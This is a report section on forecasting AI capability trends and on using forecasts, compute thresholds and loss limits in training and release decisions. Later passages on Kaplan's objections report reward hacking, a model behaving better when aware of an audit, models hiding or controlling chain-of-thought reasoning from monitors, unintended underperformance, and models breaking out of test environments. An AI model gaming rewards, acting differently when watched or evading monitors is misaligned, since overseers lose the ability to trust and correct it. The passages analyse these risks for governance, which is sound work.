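In April 2026 Epoch AI compared how well eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, forecast four measures of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data and measured the error over the following six months. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves did almost as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. On the fourth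 measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best. Curves that are equally accurate over six months can give very different forecasts over five years.

This problem is worse for METR's time horizons, because they grow exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three starting years. The last column below projects horizons at each of these rates, starting from METR's estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

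| Models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 36 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 89 hours |

The choice of starting year changes the forecast almost fivefold. Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours that November, which lies between the first two forecasts, but they measured it on new tasks. At their doubling time of 3.6 months, 27 hours in November implies a horizon of four or five hours for the best model of February 2026. METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that February, though with a very wide range. The new tasks are probably harder for models than older tasks that take humans the same time, so the 27-hour and 12-hour figures shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line.

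METR's January revision shows how much its estimates depend on the tasks used. With the new set of tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, mainly because METR had changed the tasks.

Other measures show differently shaped trends. *AI in 2025* compares three measures over the same period and finds that progress was linear on Epoch's index, exponential on the software tasks that METR uses, and slower after o1 on the demand-level scales of Zhou and colleagues. Progress on single benchmarks is even less regular. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two models are only 12.5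 points apart on Epoch's index.

### When to expect a trend to end

Exponential growth has to stop eventually, so a forecaster may prefer a curve that levels off. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that horizons would soon flatten. The next model released did not fit that forecast, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts. The essay compares this with official forecasts of solar power, which wrongly predicted year after year that growth would level off.

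Some algebra shows why the mistake is so easy to make. Suppose that the horizon h follows an S-shaped curve with ceiling K, growth rate r and midpoint t₀. Early on, the curve is nearly the same as the exponential Ke^{r(t−t₀)}, and it falls short of it by the fraction

$$1-\frac{h}{K e^{r(t-t_0)}} = \frac{h}{K}$$

At a tenth of its ceiling, the horizon is only 10% below the exponential. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two, so the slowdown would be hard to see until the horizon had reached about half its ceiling, with only one doubling left. Data from before that point are almost no help in estimating the ceiling.

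Astral Codex Ten argues that, without knowledge of the cause, a forecaster should expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's lifetime, a trend that is T years old has a probability of

$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

Progress since 2019 had continued for about seven years when the essay appeared. The formula gives it a 50% chance of continuing for at least another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two.

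The result depends heavily on what counts as the trend. By August 2025, models had been improving for seven years, but they had kept up the pace of about 14 index points a year for less than one year. By the same formula, that pace had only a 42% chance of lasting until November 2026. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that models will keep improving, but much less confident about how fast.

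A known cause should override this default. An engineer who understands a type of jet engine can work out its top speed without extrapolating from a trend. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined whether compute, power or data would stop growing before 2030 and found that the obstacles were probably surmountable. That is a reason to expect these inputs to keep growing, but predicting abilities from them still relies on a fitted trend.

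The psychologist Gary Marcus objects to that last step. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that METR's graph does not show what caused the improvements. He suspects that much of the recent gain comes from added tools, such as programs that run and check code, and he sees no evidence that the curves will continue. But a forecaster who doesn't know the cause can't rule out faster growth either, and growth sped up in 2026.

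METR looked for the cause at Anthropic. The scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of it. The cause matters for forecasting because, if it is mainly AI's help, better models should speed up the research further, whereas growth in spending will slow when budgets run out.

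Some of the evidence is also not public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration clear.

### Benchmark trends and real work

In November 2026, Naam objected that forecasters wrongly use these trends to predict real work, above all AI research, though he accepts that the trends may describe benchmarks correctly. In September 2026, OpenAI had published its agents' success rates on real research tasks of different lengths for each month from January to July, and it extended the series in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. From these data, Naam derived the 80% horizons given earlier, which are 33 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies at OpenAI and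 41 times shorter at Google.

Whether this gap stays constant matters more to a forecaster than its size. If it stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work would lag the benchmarks by about a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is widening. OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. If that continues, the lag will grow.

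One weakness of Naam's comparison is that he estimated the benchmark horizons from index scores, using the rule that five points equal one doubling, rather than from METR measurements of the same models. Four months is also a short time to establish a trend, and staff may have begun handing over harder work as the agents improved, which would hold success rates down. The main difficulty would remain even without these weaknesses, because a benchmark has to consist of tasks a program can score. A forecast of a METR horizon is a forecast about such tasks, and the only way to turn it into a forecast about office work is to collect more records like OpenAI's.

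### How expert forecasters have done

Human forecasters can consider plans, budgets and rumours, which trend curves leave out. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of June 2022 benchmark scores from the platform Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 57.1% on the MMLU exam. The best scores were actually 50.3% and 67.5%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

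By 2025 some forecasters were instead overestimating the pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, models reached 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. The actual best score was about 75%, according to a comment in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably good arguments for a METR horizon of eight hours by that month, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the horizon doubled about every 135 days over 2025, faster than before but without the large jump he had considered possible.

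Forecasters also seem to overreact to the latest result. When GPT-5 came out with a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success, another commenter in the same thread took this as strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, which had the horizon reaching four hours at the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, according to Naam, so the curve was only a few months early.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had the opposite experience. In January 2026 she forecast that time horizons would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours in February, she wrote that she had underestimated progress, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. *AI Progress Accelerates*, a summary of her revision, puts her new forecast at more than 100 hours. METR's best figure was 27 hours in late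 November, so her first forecast looks more accurate than the revised one, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

### From the best model to a planned one

At best, these methods can give a range of scores on a known test by a certain date. The record on Epoch's index was 174 in November 2026. If it rose by 14 to 27 points a year, it would be between 181 and 188 in May 2027. Allowing three points either way for measurement error widens the range to 178–191. That range is useful for planning, but it doesn't account for another change like the arrival of reasoning models.

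It also applies only to the best model from any developer. Among the models on Epoch's list released in July 2026, scores ranged from 145 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 162 for Claude Opus 5, a difference of more than a year's progress at the usual rate. To place a planned model in that range, a forecaster needs to know its size, its purpose and how its developer's earlier models compared with the best ones.

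Forecasters cannot extend a trend for a task that nobody has turned into a test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from before large language models. In 2013, a forecaster could have extended the trend in speech recognition by two years, but could not have predicted from it that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. Observational scaling laws can connect a new task to old benchmarks, but only after several existing models have tried the task and some have had a little success. A developer worried about a particular ability therefore has to build the test and run it on today's models before using any of these methods.

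## Using forecasts and measurements to decide whether to train or release

A developer has to decide whether to train a model before anyone can test it, and whether to release it before anyone knows everything it can do. Developers usually name a dangerous ability in advance, watch for it with forecasts and tests, and act before a model reaches it, leaving a margin for error. At the current pace of progress, that margin has to be large. In an example below, a threshold about 50% above the best public result is only two months away, and companies' unreleased models may already have reached it.

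### Four chances to stop

| Decision | What the developer has to go on | What stopping costs |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | the plan, and forecasts of loss and of scores on existing tests | a delay |
| During pretraining | measured loss, and tests of unfinished copies | computing already paid for |
| Before internal use | quick tests of the finished model | the model's help with research |
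| Before release | slower tests, outside evaluators, experience of internal use | sales |

Before pretraining, nobody can forecast abilities that have no test, so the decision to train tends to depend on whether the safeguards are ready. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and Amodei will extend the delay if progress on security is too slow. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see pretraining begin. The article accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its stock-market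 prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

During pretraining, the developer can compare the measured loss with the forecast and can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Testing a raw checkpoint underestimates the model's abilities because its learning rate has not come down yet, which raises its loss, and it has had no post-training. To correct for this, the developer can train a copy briefly while lowering the learning rate, then give it a little reinforcement learning on the tasks of concern.

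Developers need to test more often when scores rise steeply with compute. On the invented multiple-choice test from earlier, accuracy rises from 28% at 10²³ FLOP to 56% at 10²⁴. A developer who tested only at those two points wouldn't see the rise until the score had doubled. Testing after each doubling of compute as well would show scores of 33%, 41% and 52% along the way, so the developer could stop the run earlier.

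Anthropic's staff often use a finished model long before the public does. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model with a pretraining loss of 0.238, close to the 0.237 of Claude Fable 5.2, which the company released in November. By then Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2.

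Amodei wants the law to require a risk assessment before each training run and before internal use, as well as before release. thezvi likes the idea but can't see how a law could specify a report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is probably enough for automated tests, but METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research took several months.

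Before release, the developer can add slower and more realistic tests. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. The report also describes the published safety frameworks in which some developers name the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards and explain when they will test for those abilities.

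Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025 version) commit to estimating when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built, running lighter tests at set points during development, and keeping a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. The code lets each company decide the size of the margin.

A government may also influence a release. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. No test before release finds everything a model can do. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may discover new abilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw or retrain a model. A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights.

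### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers who want a rule to apply before training have mostly based it on training compute, because a developer can calculate that from the training plan. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心.

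Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* argues that compute was a reasonable proxy for ability when the EU drafted its law. Pretraining then accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more compute fairly reliably produced a stronger model. Developers have since come to rely on training with another model's outputs, model-generated text, and reinforcement learning, and the rules often don't count the compute these methods use. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already warned lawmakers that their rules assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs.

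Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A model can therefore be among the best in the world and still fall below the threshold in California and New York. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research.

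Anthropic has asked since June for a compute threshold of 10²⁵. Patel and Han's experiments with small models suggest that developers need about 1.9 times less compute each year to get the same result. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about three and a half years of progress, after which lawmakers would have to lower it again. Each cut would also cover more developers whose models are far from the frontier.

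The best defence of compute thresholds is that they only need to identify which companies to question, and they still do that fairly well. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, so the law affects the company even though most of its recent models are below the threshold. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, generated data and reinforcement learning all use it.

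A rule could therefore limit a company's total compute instead of the compute used in a single training run. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for capping the compute a company uses to make AI more capable. The definition counts some harmless work to avoid missing work that speeds up progress, and it leaves out activities that take little compute. It would be hard to apply because somebody has to classify what a company does with its chips, and the company has a reason to mislabel work that counts toward the cap.

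### How large a margin

A threshold on ability itself avoids the weaknesses of compute, but the developer has to act before a model reaches it. Suppose a company decides that it needs much stronger safeguards once a model's 50% time horizon reaches 40 hours. The figure is only an illustration. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. If h is the present horizon, H the threshold and T the doubling time, the time left is

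$$t = T\log_2\frac{H}{h} = 3.6 \times \log_2\frac{40}{27} \approx 2.0 \text{ months}$$

A company that tested every three months could measure 27 hours at one test and 48 at the next. It therefore has to test more often than every two months, and it still needs time to respond to the results.

The next table shows how the number of months left depends on the doubling time and the current horizon. The seven-month doubling time is the one METR first measured for the years since 2019. The doubling time would be 1.8 months if progress became twice as fast as it is now.

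| Doubling time | Horizon now 20 hours | Horizon now 27 hours | Horizon now 35 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3.6 months | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 months | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

An error in the measured horizon can matter as much as an error in the doubling time. Lee reported that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. If the true horizon were 5 hours, the threshold would be almost eleven months away at the current pace, but if it were 66 hours, the model would already have passed it.

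The company can turn these considerations into a level at which to act:

$$h_{\text{act}} = \frac{H}{u \cdot 2^{(\tau+\delta)/T}}$$

Here τ is the time between tests, δ is the time needed to put the safeguards in place, and u is the factor by which a test might understate the horizon. With monthly tests, a month to respond and perfect measurement (u = 1), the company should act at 27 hours, meaning now. If the test might understate the horizon by a factor of two (u = 2), the company should act at about 14 hours, which the best public models would have passed in the summer of 2026 on this trend.

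Whether to be that cautious depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the 95% range around the 27-hour estimate runs from half to double that figure, there is about a 13% chance that the true horizon is already above 40 hours, and in another month the chance will be nearly 30%. If precautions cost c and prevent a loss of K, they are worth taking when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds c/K. If the loss is 20 times the cost of the precautions, c/K is 5%, which is already below the 13% chance, so the company should not wait for another test.

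The calculation also starts from public models. Anthropic's August model matched the loss of the model it released in November, and its September model already had a higher index score. A two-month lead would use up the whole margin in this example.

### Acting on an expected ability

In November 2026, Anthropic used a forecast to decide that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is the point at which AI's help with research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November, the company wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. Zinner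 (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go.

Observation alone could hardly have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR estimated the speed-up at the company to be about twofold, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and the threshold was in the middle of that range. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. A company that waits for certainty in such a case will probably act long after crossing the threshold.

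But outsiders find it hard to check an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and describe what was missing. Some of the underlying quantities are easier to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how computing power is allocated. By its measure, Claude led 26% of research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

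### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

In his November post for OpenAI, Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity is available earlier than any test of a finished model. Developers would not go past a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. PYMNTS notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

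The case for loss is that it summarizes general ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and may help developers anticipate abilities that nobody has a test for. It is also available before reinforcement learning begins. Loss falls when a developer finds a more efficient method, so it reflects improvements that a measure of compute misses. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, prefers loss to compute for this reason.

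Pachocki concedes the weaknesses discussed in earlier sections: developers' figures are hard to compare, loss misses the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, and nobody knows how low it can go. In a list that Mint reproduces, he adds that loss does not correspond to any task people care about.

It is also hard to say when a limit would start to bind. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心, and Pachocki expects new abilities of an unknown kind at about 0.70. At the rate before 2026, loss would take nearly a year and a half to fall that far. At the 2026 rate that METR estimated, 0.156 a year, it would take about two and a half months, and negotiators might need longer than that just to agree on a test text.

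### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan considers loss an excellent tool for research and forecasting but a poor basis for a limit. He objects, among other things, that large-scale reinforcement learning raises ability without lowering the loss. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3 (see the figures for OpenAI's models in an earlier section). In OpenAI's defense, Pachocki named this weakness himself and asked for "other measurements" too. Larsen and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, see the weakness as a reason to add further limits rather than reject this one.

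Kaplan also expects developers to distort the measured loss once it becomes a limit. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of a run, train on an objective other than plain next-token prediction, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. These changes need not be deliberate cheating or harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss.

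A rough calculation shows how easy it would be. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and one kind of token makes up a thousandth of the test text. If a quirk of training cuts the probability the model gives that kind of token from 0.5 to one in a billion, the loss rises by 0.001 × (20.7 − 0.7) = 0.02, to 0.72. That increase is about a year's progress at OpenAI's rate before 2026, but few users would notice the difference.

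Larsen and colleagues agree that a company could game a loss limit, but they think auditors would catch the worst cases by reading the training code and data, and by briefly training the model to see whether its loss drops. They worry more about changes that may or may not count as gaming, such as a new tokenizer or a switch to predicting several tokens at once. They think developers could start with an imperfect standard and amend it.

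Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring flaw in even one can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. He gives the results of an automated audit of four models post-trained at about the same time, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour.

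| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The trend favours larger base models, but it rests on only four models, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being audited, so it may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also does not show what would happen if a company gave a small model much more reinforcement learning than a large one, which is what Kaplan fears.

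OpenAI's strongest reply is its finding that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less evidence for a monitor that reads it. Kaplan accepts this finding and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than earlier models could. He responds that monitoring models can improve along with the models they watch. That may work for catching specific acts, such as breaking out of a test environment, but it does less to recover reasoning that the model never wrote down.

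Kaplan would replace a single limit with several measures. Loss would remain as an early warning, alongside a capability index for the finished model, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators based at each company would check the figures, including those for unreleased models, and companies would observe a waiting period before using a new model for research. Faisal reports that Kaplan supports sharing loss data.

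Kaplan argues that an index is harder to game than loss, because a company that wants a low score has to make its product worse or lie about it. But GPT-6 Astra did worse than it could on some research tasks, though no one intended it to, so an honest company could report a score that is too low. The index is also measured after training, when the company has already paid for the model and someone could steal it.

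### Unused advances

Larsen and colleagues raise a problem that neither company's proposal solves. Developers who may not train past a certain loss still have a strong incentive to look for better training methods, and the unused discoveries would accumulate. Somebody could steal or leak them. If the limit ended, or if one company broke it, those free to train could quickly return to something close to the old trend. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.9 times a year, a developer that resumed training after two years under a limit could immediately get 3.6 times as much from the same compute.

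They reply that nearly every way of slowing AI down builds up a stockpile that could later fuel a burst of progress. Moving chips from capability research to safety work leaves chips that a company can move back, and delaying a release leaves a finished model ready to release. The stockpile makes a limit harmful overall only if the later burst does more damage than the extra time prevents, and regulators could soften the burst by raising the limit in small steps. OpenAI's proposal would store up somewhat less than a limit on all capabilities because it would let post-training continue.

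Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be worth having even as it stands if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods. That restriction would be harder to enforce than the limit itself, which an auditor can check by rerunning a loss test, because an auditor can't easily find ideas that researchers haven't used yet.
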